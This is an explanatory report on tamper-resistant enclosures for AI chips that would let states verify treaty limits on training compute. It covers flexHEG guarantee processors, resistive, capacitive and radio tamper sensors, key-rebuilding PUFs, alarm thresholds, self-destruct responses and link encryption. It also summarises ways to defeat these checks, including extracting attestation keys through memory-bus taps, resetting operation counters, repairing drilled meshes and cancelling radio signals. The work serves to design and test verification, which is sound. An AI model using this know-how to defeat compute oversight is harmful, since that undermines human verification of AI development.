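# Tamper-resistant enclosures for AI accelerators in verifying international agreements

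## What is a tamper-resistant enclosure for AI chips, and why would a treaty need one?

A tamper-resistant enclosure is a physical barrier around a piece of electronics, built so that anyone who gets through it leaves a trace or sets off a reaction. Manufacturers have used them for decades to protect cryptographic processors, mostly to keep secret keys from thieves. In 2024 a small group of researchers proposed enclosing the chips that train and run AI models in the same way, so that states could check each other's compliance with an agreement limiting AI development. This is harder than protecting a bank's device from strangers, because under a treaty the enclosure has to keep out the device's own owner.

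Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Each state owns its data centres, employs the technicians in them, and can take any chip to a laboratory for as long as it likes. It can also lie about what the chips are doing. For example, a developer could declare 80% of a facility's computing as inference (running finished models for users) and 20% as training, when the whole facility is working on a single large training run (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Inside one country, a cloud provider might catch this. Between rivals, there may be nobody who can. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think it extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust with that much access. They propose using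 hardware fitted to the chips instead.

### Accelerators, interconnect and signed reports

The chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. These processors are built for the heavy arithmetic of AI and have fast memory packaged beside them. They share circuit boards with other parts. In Nvidia's NVL72 design, which links 72 accelerators, each board carries two accelerators, an ordinary processor (CPU) and two network cards. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between accelerators, within a rack and between racks.

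An inspector has to monitor the interconnect because training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators working at once. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its largest Llama 3 model. An inspector watching any one of those chips would seem to see standard matrix multiplication, and only the data flowing between the chips would show that they were all working on the same model.

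The natural way to report on all this remotely is attestation. The hardware measures the software loaded onto it and signs the measurement with a key held inside the chip, and a distant party checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Processors with this ability usually also have a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave: a protected region that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read. (An enclave is a feature of the chip's circuitry. An enclosure is a wall around the chip. The similar names cause trouble.)

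Nvidia sells a version for AI under the name confidential computing. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware mechanisms for treaties, listed the lack of support for several GPUs at once as the technology's central limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), from August, describes a system that has this support and encrypts the links between GPUs in hardware. This is progress, but attesting one such system still falls short of attesting a run across thousands of accelerators.

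A valid signature is also not enough to show that a state kept to a treaty. Suppose the treaty limits each training run to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a device counts the operations and signs the total. The device holds a private key *k* and sends a message *m*, "4 × 10²⁵ operations", with the signature Sign(*k*, *m*). The inspector checks the signature with the matching public key, and it passes. The inspector now knows only that someone holding *k* signed *m*. To conclude that the state complied, the inspector also needs to know that *k* has never left the device and that *m* matches what the accelerator did.

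A state with a laboratory can attack either the key or the counter. If it extracts the signing key *k*, it can sign any total on a laptop. If it cannot reach the key, it can tamper with the counter instead. Suppose a training run takes 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations and technicians reset the counter after the first 10²⁶. The device then signs a total of 4 × 10²⁵ with the genuine key. To an inspector, both forgeries look the same as an honest report. Better cryptography would not help, because neither attack breaks the cryptography.

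### What researchers did to server enclaves in 2025

University laboratories have shown that they can extract attestation keys from servers. In autumn 2025, two academic teams disclosed three attacks within weeks of each other, all requiring physical access to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Intel attributes WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue and Battering RAM to KU Leuven and Birmingham, and acknowledges that both could expose the attestation keys of its older enclave technology. In the third attack, TEE.fail, the Georgia Tech and Purdue team extended WireTap to the newer memory used by current servers. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the team as saying that it obtained secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5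 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

The researchers also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation without having to get inside the GPU. Nvidia's scheme relies on the CPU's protected environment as its anchor of trust. With keys taken from the CPU, the researchers could run AI workloads with no protection and defeat the check that was supposed to reveal this.

Intel (2025) responded that TEE.fail did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are outside what the product protects against, and AMD took the same position. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to handle. The vendors' position makes some commercial sense. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chipmakers have moved towards enclaves that trade resistance to physical attack for very low overhead, and that customers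 trust the cloud company to guard the building. A treaty cannot rely on that trust, because the company may answer to the state under inspection.

Most research on richer kinds of attestation has the same gap. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large generative models, treats the H100 as trusted hardware and excludes physical attacks, including simply swapping the GPU for another. The 2025 attacks show what an owner can do when there is no enclosure. None of them targeted a sealed device, so they are no evidence of how well an enclosure would resist attack.

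### The flexHEG proposal

The most developed proposal for filling the gap is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It has two components. The first, a guarantee processor, is a small, auditable computer that monitors what the accelerator does, checks it against agreed rules and signs the result. The second, a secure enclosure, surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor, and protects them from the owner. One enclosure might hold a single accelerator or several.

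The separate processor is there partly for trust, because no rival state could audit an accelerator's huge proprietary design. If the processor is small and its plans are published, other states can physically scan randomly chosen samples and compare the scans with the plans. The processor also protects secrets, since it can check the details locally and release only a bare statement, such as "this model took fewer than *X* operations to train".

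Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to count operations across many chips. Each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator that has contributed to its data, and sends the log with any data it passes on. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and passes its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the outcome back. If each chip kept one running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With separate entries (A: 2,000, B: 1,000), A keeps the higher value for each source and gets the correct 3,000. The log would take up roughly 30 megabytes for a million sources. Because every total depends on entries made by other devices, a false entry from one opened enclosure would also make the other devices' totals wrong.

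The idea has changed a good deal since it first appeared. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, set the extreme standard that even highly sophisticated tampering should offer no technically viable way to bypass the check without leaving the chip permanently inoperable. The chips themselves would enforce rules agreed by several governments, removing the need for chip registries or human inspections. The memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

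An interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, followed, dated 23 August 2024. It was written by James Petrie, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Nora Ammann and David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The report still called the guarantee processor a "secure processor", and its enclosure still destroyed the accelerator's function on any breach. Petrie and his colleagues were confident that some version of the design was feasible, but unsure how secure it could be.

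ARIA then commissioned three reports, all published in April 2025. The same four people wrote the overview, Petrie and Aarne wrote the technical volume, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covered the uses between states. By then the authors had concluded that key parts of Dalrymple's original vision were probably infeasible, technically and politically, at least for early versions. One reason was that a chip cannot observe malicious intent. The memo had also aimed to avoid both physical inspections and a registry of devices, but nobody could justify trusting the tamper protection to be essentially flawless before it had been widely used in the real world. Occasional inspections were therefore "likely a practical necessity", and inspections require a registry of each device's owner and location.

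The 2025 reports therefore treat automatic enforcement as one possible configuration. In another, flexHEG devices only verify compliance, and states respond to violations through ordinary political means. The choice between them largely determines what kind of enclosure a treaty needs.

### Evidence or response

A tamper-resistant enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a sign of intrusion that a later inspection or measurement can find. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion as it happens and responds immediately, for example by erasing keys or disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne match each kind to a different kind of opponent.

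A state whose compliance others are verifying can be modeled as a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay undetected. A state prepared to break the treaty in public would have no use for a verification system. On this view, tamper evidence is enough against a covert adversary, provided that tampering with a large number of devices could not go unnoticed. To hide a forbidden training run, the state would have to corrupt the reports of a great many accelerators, and each opened enclosure would give inspectors another chance to find the damage. The enclosure does not need to respond at the moment of intrusion, because the prospect of later discovery is what deters the state.

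An overt adversary is willing to break the agreement openly. It may assign thousands of engineers to cut the enclosures open in full view and remove whatever restricts the chips. Marks on the casing then add nothing to what the other parties already know, and the accelerators can go on training. So if the treaty makes a promise about the future ("these chips will never exceed the ceiling"), Petrie and Aarne require a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can get around the guarantee. Erasing the signing key would not be enough, because it stops false reports, which an overt violator no longer needs, but leaves the accelerator working.

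| | Verification of past use | Enforcement of future rules |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Covert adversary | Covert or overt adversary |
| What the enclosure must do | Show later that someone opened it | Disable the accelerator before the rules can be removed |
| What else the treaty relies on | Inspections and a political reaction | The response working every time, on every device |

In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues limited the case for evidence alone to situations where inspectors can reach the chips and misuse does not need to be prevented immediately. The second condition could fail if a few weeks of unrestricted training were enough for a decisive advantage. A covert adversary might then plan to drop its secrecy, and a broken seal found after a month would come too late. Evidence alone also does not cover theft, because an adversary may need to open only one device to steal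 a valuable model's weights, whereas forging a fleet's reports may take thousands.

However, a state will hesitate to fill its data centres with chips that can destroy themselves, particularly if a rival helped to design them, and Petrie and Aarne list sabotage through hidden flaws among the threats. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They also concede that even perfect enforcement would not bind a state that makes its own chips, since it could leave the agreement gradually by producing new ones without the guarantees. Because enforcement covers only existing chips, it would delay such a state's departure from the agreement.

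Tamper evidence therefore looks like the more reasonable target for a first treaty, and Petrie and Aarne choose it for their development plan. The enclosure is a milestone in that plan, meaning a demonstrated capability on which other verification steps depend. The first project is a tamper-evident enclosure. The second, a trustworthy guarantee processor, requires the physical security from the first. The third, an accurate record of what the accelerators computed, requires the processor, and the fourth, automated checking of that record against treaty rules, requires both the record and the processor. Engineers can work on much of this in parallel, as Petrie and Aarne expect, but a state relying on the finished system would be relying on the enclosure at every step. The sequence does not include a tamper-responsive enclosure that could hold off an overt state. Petrie and Aarne suggest a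 separate project for that if promising approaches emerge, perhaps led by governments with access to classified work on hardware security.

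## How does an enclosure detect and respond to tampering?

Most enclosures detect an intrusion by comparing two measurements. When the manufacturer seals the device, a circuit inside records a physical property of the enclosure, such as the resistance of a wire or the way radio waves bounce between the walls. The circuit later repeats the measurement and raises an alarm if the two results differ by more than a set threshold. This is difficult because these properties also drift without tampering, mainly due to temperature, and because an owner with unlimited access can disconnect the power and work on the device while the circuit isn't measuring.

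### Meshes that measure resistance

A security mesh surrounds the device with a dense pattern of conductors. Cutting or piercing the mesh changes its electrical properties. In the simplest kind, a circuit measures the resistance of the conductors. A severed conductor stops carrying current, and a tool that bridges two conductors gives the current a shorter path.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) describes the mesh around one of IBM's cryptographic modules. The mesh is a polymer sheet covered in opaque resin, with winding tracks on four layers. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are at most 300 micrometres apart. The tracks leave no visible gaps, and their layout varies between devices, which makes it harder to plan an attack on one unit by dissecting another. The module stores its keys in memory that loses its contents without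 power, so the alarm circuit can erase them at once.

This design needs a battery from the day the factory arms it. If the battery runs out, the keys are lost and nobody can vouch for the device. Heat, cold and vibration in transit can cause false alarms, so manufacturers typically ship such modules in insulated boxes with gel packs. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, add that a battery-backed circuit responds instantly but has too little power for very sensitive measurements. Resistance is also fairly easy to imitate. If the mesh loses power, an attacker can measure a track and replace it with a resistor of the same value.

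Temperature changes further limit what the measurement can detect. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per kelvin, so warming a copper track by 20 K raises its resistance by about 7.8%. An alarm that has to stay silent through a 20 K change needs a threshold of about 8%. If an intruder cut and repaired the track, and the repair lowered its resistance by 1%, the alarm would not detect it.

A differential measurement takes the ratio of the resistances of two identical tracks placed side by side. Warming raises both resistances by 7.8%, so the ratio stays at 1. If an intrusion lowers one track's resistance by 1%, the ratio moves to 0.99 at any temperature, so the designer can set the threshold at, say, 0.3%. This works only while both tracks are equally warm. If one is 2 K hotter than the other, the ratio shifts by about 0.7%, nearly as much as the intrusion shifts it. That matters for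 AI hardware because a single Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne, and the heat will not spread evenly over the enclosure.

### Meshes that measure capacitance

Two conductors separated by an insulator store charge, and their capacitance depends on their size, their spacing and whatever is nearby. Cutting a conductor changes the capacitance, and bringing a tool close can change it too. Immler and colleagues used this principle to build a cover 0.24 mm thick from ordinary flexible circuit board. Sixteen electrodes in one layer cross sixteen in another, which gives 256 sensing regions, with grounded copper shields above and below. The electrodes' tracks are 100 micrometres wide and 100 micrometres apart, so a 0.3 mm drill must cut at least one electrode in each layer.

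Each region has a capacitance of about 50 picofarads, and neighbouring regions differ by no more than about 132 femtofarads, or under 0.3%. To measure such a small difference, the circuit drives two neighbouring electrodes with sine waves of equal size and opposite phase. The equal parts of the two capacitances cancel out, leaving only the difference. The 256 regions yield 128 differential readings. The circuit then subtracts the average of each group of 16 to remove temperature drift, which moves a whole group together.

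While the device is running, the circuit alternates between several checks. One tests for broken or shorted tracks. Another scans all 128 differences, which takes about 38 milliseconds, and raises an alarm if any of them has changed too much since start-up or too quickly since the last scan. Damage that affects both electrodes of a pair equally partly cancels out in these differences, so the circuit also measures each region's total capacitance and raises an alarm if one differs by more than 15% from the average of all 256.

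These checks need power. The same cover can also protect a device that has been switched off, by a different route.

### Rebuilding a key from the enclosure

No two covers from a production line are identical, because etching leaves the tracks with rough edges and uneven widths. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or structure that turns such irregularities into a secret that is hard to copy. An early PUF was a coating on a single chip. In Immler and colleagues' cover, the 128 differential readings supply the secret. The device computes a key from them each time it starts and uses that key to decrypt everything else.

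The device derives its key from readings of the mesh and does not store the key while it is off, so it has nothing to erase and needs no battery. If someone damages the mesh while the device is off, the readings change and the key comes out wrong. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes how the device then loses everything that depends on the key. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) counts the ability to power off completely as a main advantage over enclosures that rely on an alarm.

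However, a key has to be exactly right, and no two measurements of a capacitance agree exactly. The device therefore rounds the measurements and then applies error correction.

For example, the rounding might divide the possible readings into intervals 6 femtofarads wide and give each a symbol, with D for 18 to 24, E for 24 to 30 and F for 30 to 36. At the factory, one reading is 23, so its symbol is D. The factory stores the reading's offset from the middle of its interval, which is +2. A year later, noise pushes the reading to 24.5. That would round to E, but subtracting the stored 2 gives 22.5, which is D again. If drilling instead raises the reading by 10, to 33, subtracting 2 gives 31, and the symbol is F. An attacker who finds the stored offset does not learn the symbol, because a reading in any of the intervals could have that offset.

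Immler and colleagues could hold rounding errors to 0.1% per reading at room temperature. With 128 readings, about one start-up in eight would still contain at least one wrong symbol, so the device uses an error-correcting code. At the factory it stores some redundant check data, which it later uses to find and correct a small number of wrong symbols. A code that corrected many would also correct the errors caused by drilling.

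*The Wiretap Channel* calls this conflict between sensitivity to attack and tolerance of the environment a dilemma. For the cover, intervals of about 3.4 femtofarads were wide enough for noise at a steady temperature, but the team used about 6.6 femtofarads in its attack analysis to allow for a changing environment. With the wider intervals, an intruder can shift a reading further before the symbol changes, and each reading contributes about 4.2 bits to the key instead of 5.2.

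Rebuilding the key is also slow. A single scan is too noisy, so the device averages several. In the prototype, ten scans cut the noise from 130 units to 39 and took 384 milliseconds, and twenty cut it to 29 and took 768. Halving the noise takes four times as many scans. Decoding and decryption add more time, and Petrie and Aarne allow for seconds in total. An active sensor can react within milliseconds because it only has to detect that a reading has changed, whereas the PUF has to recover every symbol. A device that relied on its PUF alone could lose its secrets to a quick attack while it was running, so Immler and colleagues combine the PUF with continuous checks.

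The team made 115 covers and drilled into several. An unrepaired hole of 0.3 mm spoiled at least 23 of the 128 readings, and the check for broken tracks would have caught it anyway. When the researchers reconnected the severed tracks, the damage was smaller:

| Hole and repair | Readings spoiled | Secret information destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm, no repair | at least 23 | about 80 bits |
| 5 mm, tracks reconnected | 18 | about 62 bits |
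| 0.3 mm, tracks reconnected | 8 | about 28 bits |

Twenty-eight bits leaves only a few hundred million possibilities, which an attacker who had somehow learned all the other readings could try on an ordinary computer. The measurement of total capacitance still showed the damage clearly in every case, so the cover's resistance to a careful repair depends on that check and on the chip that performs it.

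These results are encouraging for a cheap, standard manufacturing process, but the designers tested their own design. They left the final error-correcting code to later work, so they counted spoiled readings rather than showing that a finished device would fail to start. They also examined in detail only holes of at least 0.3 mm, and aimed for security comparable to the third of four levels in the US standard for cryptographic modules. On the other hand, they gave themselves advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as making some of the repairs from the inside before mounting the cover.

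### Radio waves inside the box

Radio can monitor the whole space inside a metal case with a couple of antennas, whereas a mesh has to cover every surface. Radio can also be added to existing machines. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues placed two antennas inside a case and measured how strongly signals at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz travelled from one to the other. The waves reflect off everything in the case, so inserting even a thin needle changes the measurements.

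The system compares a reading with the reference by computing a distance for each frequency. If the signal's strength was *a* at the start and is *b* now, the distance is 1 − 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²). The distance is 0 when the strength hasn't changed, 0.2 when it has halved, and close to 1 when the two values are very different. The system then averages the distances over all frequencies and checks the result against its threshold.

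A robot then pushed metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected needles only 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm deep. A harder test ran for ten days on a working server, with fans turning and the processor load alternating between idle and full about every three hours. The researchers first recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. With a laboratory instrument, they detected a 1 mm needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, with no false alarms. Radio chips costing under $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

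The 117 positions all lay in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. Another region was in radio shadow and would have needed more antennas. Detection is also weak close to the walls, and the server's main board sits near the bottom of the case, so Staat and colleagues expect its underside to be open to attack. They tested only metal needles and suggest testing plastic ones next, since plastic disturbs radio waves far less.

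Like a resistive mesh, the system needs a battery to keep measuring when external power is cut, because a gap in the measurements would give someone time to alter the monitor itself. Each reading took between 250 and 700 milliseconds, though the researchers had not tried to shorten this time. For now, the system is much slower than a good mesh, but it covers a far larger volume.

An attacker might also transmit a signal to cancel out the effect of the intrusion. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence in which a panel of 64 small reflectors inside a desktop computer switches between settings that the attacker does not know. The right cancelling signal depends on the setting, so the attacker has to guess. In the frequency ranges where the panel had the most effect, the simulated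 attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

### Moving meshes and other sensors

Götte and Scheuermann designed an "inertial" hardware security module (a protected computer for cryptographic keys) whose protective mesh rotates, at more than 500 revolutions per minute according to Staat and colleagues. An attacker cannot easily drill or rewire a moving mesh, and an accelerometer on the rotating part detects any attempt to stop it. The mesh can therefore be coarse and cheap. However, the motor and sensors need continuous power, and a spinning shell is awkward to fit around a server tray full of cables and pipes.

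Designers usually add simpler sensors that each guard against one kind of attack. A light sensor in a sealed, dark enclosure responds when someone makes an opening. A temperature sensor can detect an attempt to freeze the device, which would make secrets stay in its memory longer after it loses power. Voltage sensors detect glitches, the brief disturbances that attackers use to make a processor skip a security check. Radiation sensors respond to X-rays, but not if the device is off and has no battery. Immler and colleagues X-rayed their cover and could see the mesh through the copper shield, but they found nothing in the images that revealed the capacitances.

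### Setting the threshold

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more intrusions but also produces more false alarms. This tradeoff gets harder to manage as the number of devices grows. For example, 10,000 enclosures, each sampled 100 times a second, produce a million readings a second, or about 3.2 × 10¹³ a year. For the whole group to average fewer than one false alarm a year, the chance of a false alarm on any one reading must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

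If the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) and the readings are independent, the threshold has to be about 7.5 standard deviations from the normal value. A threshold of 5 standard deviations would cause a false alarm somewhere in the fleet every 3.5 seconds, and a threshold of 6 would cause one every 17 minutes.

Averaging recovers some of the lost sensitivity. If each enclosure averages 100 readings and makes one decision a second, the noise falls tenfold, and a threshold of about 0.7 times the original standard deviation is enough. However, the alarm may come a second later.

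Real noise can change in ways that earlier measurements don't predict, such as when a computer's fan switches on. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set a threshold that produced no false alarms with the fan off, and the system missed 24% of needle insertions. With the fan on, 83% of readings from the untouched computer were false alarms at the same threshold. When they raised the threshold until the false alarms stopped, the system missed 77% of insertions.

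The panel of reflectors helped here too. The researchers chose a setting that the fan hardly affected, and with the fan running the system matched its results without the fan, giving no false alarms and missing 23% of needle insertions. These tests used a narrow band of frequencies. In a separate test with a band 350 times as wide, the system missed none.

The absence of false alarms in the ten-day server test is also weak evidence of how rare they would be in a fleet. Staat and colleagues chose the threshold afterwards so that no normal reading exceeded it, which guaranteed that result. Even with one reading every 250 milliseconds throughout, the test would have produced about 3.5 million readings, and the 10,000 enclosures in the illustration would produce that many in under four seconds.

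Requiring several different sensors to agree before the enclosure responds could reduce false alarms. For security, however, Petrie and Aarne recommend a distributed network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker has no single point to disable. Each independent trigger adds a source of false alarms, so ten of them would each have to be ten times as reliable as a single trigger to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. How much this matters depends on the response, since a false alarm might lead to an inspector's visit in one design and the loss of an accelerator in another.

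### What the alarm sets off

Existing cryptographic modules respond by erasing their keys, and the other responses are mostly proposals.

| Response | Does it stop the chip computing? | Can it be retrofitted? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase keys | No | Yes | In use in cryptographic modules |
| Missed "all OK" signal | No | Yes, in principle | Proposed for accelerators |
| Capacitor discharge | Yes | Probably | Proposal |
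| Antifuses | Yes | No | Known component, proposed use |
| Nanothermite | Yes | Unclear | Experimental |

Erasing keys takes little energy and protects both encrypted data and signed reports, but the accelerator still works without its keys. A designer could try to prevent this by encrypting something the chip needs to run. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the firmware, which is the chip's lowest-level control software, and the coefficients the manufacturer uses to tune it, but they doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary. A state with one working copy of the firmware could unlock all its devices, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could supply that copy.

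Each accelerator could also send a frequent "all OK" signal to its monitors. Inspectors would investigate if a signal failed to arrive, so an attacker would gain nothing by destroying the transmitter. Immler and colleagues use the same idea inside their prototype, where the protected computer wipes its secrets if either of two independent signals from the sensing circuit indicates tampering. In an agreement between states, the signal is only as useful as the inspection that follows, and an ordinary network failure would look much like an attack.

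The remaining responses make the accelerator unusable. In the capacitor design, the device stores charge during normal operation and, when an alarm is triggered, releases it at a voltage high enough to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good candidate for retrofitting because it doesn't require changing the main chip's design. Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A manufacturer could spread thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only when certain ones are open, and an alarm would close them. This would be hard to undo, but the antifuses have to be built into the chip from the start. Nanothermite gives off intense heat when a small electrical pulse ignites it, and a layer on the chip's surface would burn the circuits beneath.

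*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a BSides Las Vegas talk, provides some experimental evidence on physical destruction. The speaker argues that commercial explosive charges are cheaper and better proven than custom nanothermite, and reports eight tests connected with destroying an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU. Four shattered or otherwise destroyed the chip, one dislodged it, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker calls the method suitable for immediate deployment. That seems premature, given these results and the work the talk leaves for later: certified containment, permission to ship the devices, and integration with a tamper sensor.

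An owner can unplug an accelerator and wait before tampering with it, so all the destructive responses need a battery to keep the sensors running and trigger the response. When the battery is nearly empty, the device can either destroy the accelerator or stop protecting it. The first option would also ruin spares that an honest owner had left too long in a warehouse. A physical unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery, but it can destroy only information.

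## What would be sealed, and could it still be connected, cooled and repaired?

An enclosure could surround a single chip, a whole data centre or anything in between. A small enclosure gives an attacker less surface to work on and exposes less hardware if it fails. A large one is easier to fit to existing equipment and keeps more of the links between accelerators inside. Size also affects how heat gets out and what happens when a part breaks. For AI hardware, these practical problems constrain the design about as much as security does.

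### Where to put the wall

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has several natural boundaries for an enclosure. According to Nvidia's technical description of the platform, each compute tray slides into the rack as a unit and holds network cards and two boards, each with two GPUs and a CPU. Eighteen of these trays hold the rack's 72 GPUs. Nine other trays hold the switches for NVLink, the fast interconnect that lets all the GPUs work as one machine.

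The smallest practical enclosure would surround one GPU and the memory packaged beside it. To get through it, an attacker would probably need something like a focused ion beam, a laboratory machine that cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale. The manufacturer could also fit the protection early, before the chip passes through many hands. However, the chip designer would have to help, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding protective hardware to the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They estimate that older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. An enclosure around the GPU also leaves the CPU's memory outside. In the Vera Rubin rack that memory sits in removable modules, and the 2025 attacks on server enclaves worked by tapping the connection between a CPU and its memory.

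A wall around the board encloses that connection. A wall around the tray also encloses the network cards, which matters because Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to put a guarantee processor. But a network card handles only traffic to the rest of the data centre, while traffic among the rack's 72 GPUs travels over NVLink. A guarantee processor on a sealed tray's network card would therefore miss the traffic on the busiest links leaving the tray, unless it could also read the accelerators' memory or worked with a second device on the NVLink path.

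Sealing the whole rack keeps NVLink inside the enclosure, and all data leaving it passes through a network card. A rack enclosure is also easier to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. The Vera Rubin rack keeps the footprint of its predecessor, so one rack enclosure might serve several generations. But a box 0.6 metres wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.2 metres tall has nearly 9 square metres of surface to protect, with openings for power, coolant and network cables, and one undetected hole gives access to 72 GPUs.

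The table compares the options for a state that wants to falsify reports from 16,000 accelerators, about the number Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

| Boundary | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Breaches needed for 16,000 | Links that cross the wall | Retrofit | If one accelerator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and its memory | 1 | 16,000 | NVLink, CPU link, network | Hard | Replace the sealed chip |
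| Board | 2 | 8,000 | NVLink, network | Hard | Replace or open the board |
| Tray | 4 | 4,000 | NVLink, network | Moderate | Replace or open the tray |
| Rack | 72 | 223 | Network | Easier | Use a spare inside, or open the rack |
| Building | Thousands | One or a few | Outside connections | Easiest in principle | Ordinary repair, under observation |

The last row is close to Aarne's (2025) proposal, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, to make the data centre itself verifiably secure. Its GPUs, CPUs and network chips can already attest to their identity and software, but only piecemeal. Aarne would extend attestation to the whole facility and combine it with access controls that outsiders can verify and tamper-evident cameras whose footage they can view. The operator could then prove, for example, that a model has a certain general architecture without revealing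 its weights. Aarne says this still needs research and precise standards that an agreement can refer to.

This avoids most of the engineering problems, since technicians can still open a server, but verification then depends on knowing what happens inside a very large room. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, a study that Aarne supervised, notes that someone has to check the cameras on site and that sophisticated attacks could get around them. Inspectors would also need to examine the building during construction to rule out hidden rooms, which is harder to do once it has been built.

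The boundaries can also be nested. Petrie and Aarne point out that a large enclosure makes it harder to get tools to a smaller one inside it. If a sealed tray were kept in a monitored building, an attacker would have to either work on it in view of the cameras or remove it and account for its absence.

### Protecting the links that leave

The owner controls every cable outside the wall and can splice in a device that reads or changes the data. Data on these cables therefore needs both encryption, which hides it, and authentication, which lets the receiver detect a forged or altered message.

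A treaty needs authentication because the operation logs that Petrie and Aarne propose would travel over these cables. If technicians could change an entry from 2,000 operations to 200 on the way to the next device, every later total would be too low, even if nobody touched an enclosure. The treaty also needs encryption to keep other accelerators out. Without it, a sealed accelerator could send intermediate results to thousands of unregistered chips and collect their answers, and its log would show only a small job.

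AES-GCM, a common encryption method, keeps data secret and detects tampering. The sender uses a secret key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, then combines the stream with the data. The receiver generates the same stream to recover the data. The sender also computes a short tag from the key and the encrypted message, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag doesn't match. Because the stream doesn't depend on the data, hardware can prepare it in advance and add almost no delay. The main danger is starting the counter from the same number twice with one key, since a single repeat may let an attacker work out secret key material.

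Petrie and Aarne made a rough estimate of how much computing this would take on an H100. They allow about 50 operations per byte for the encryption and half as many again for the tag, or 75 in total. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so the share of its capacity needed is:

share = bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Connection | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's capacity |
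|---|---|---|
| NVLink, to other GPUs | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| The GPU's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

(Their printed formula for PCIe uses the memory bandwidth by mistake, which would give 11%. The correct 128 GB/s gives the 0.5% they report.)

The memory row applies only if the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its memory, so enclosing the two together avoids the largest overhead. Sealing the whole rack would also avoid encrypting NVLink traffic. Each GPU in the Vera Rubin rack has 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth and about 0.4 terabytes per second of network bandwidth, counting both directions, so sealing the rack leaves about a ninth as much traffic to encrypt as sealing each GPU separately.

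Bandwidth has also grown since the H100. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting 3.6 terabytes per second takes 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 14% of an H100's total computing capacity. Chip designers therefore have a strong reason to build dedicated encryption circuits. If a guarantee processor is too slow to protect all its traffic, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking the authenticity of a pseudo-random sample, which takes much less computation but leaves the data readable.

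### Deciding who may join a cluster

Whoever hands out the encryption keys decides which accelerators can work together. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the guarantee processors do this. Suppose an operator wants accelerator A to send data to B and C:

1. The operator declares the connections, using each device's unique identifier.
2. A's guarantee processor finds the public keys of B and C. It can look them up in a local table or request them from an outside authority, which may refuse or set limits on time and bandwidth.
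3. A's guarantee processor generates a random session key and sends it to B and C, encrypting one copy with each public key.
4. The guarantee processors of B and C decrypt the session key with their private keys. They can also check that A has approval to send to them.
5. A encrypts everything it sends with the session key.

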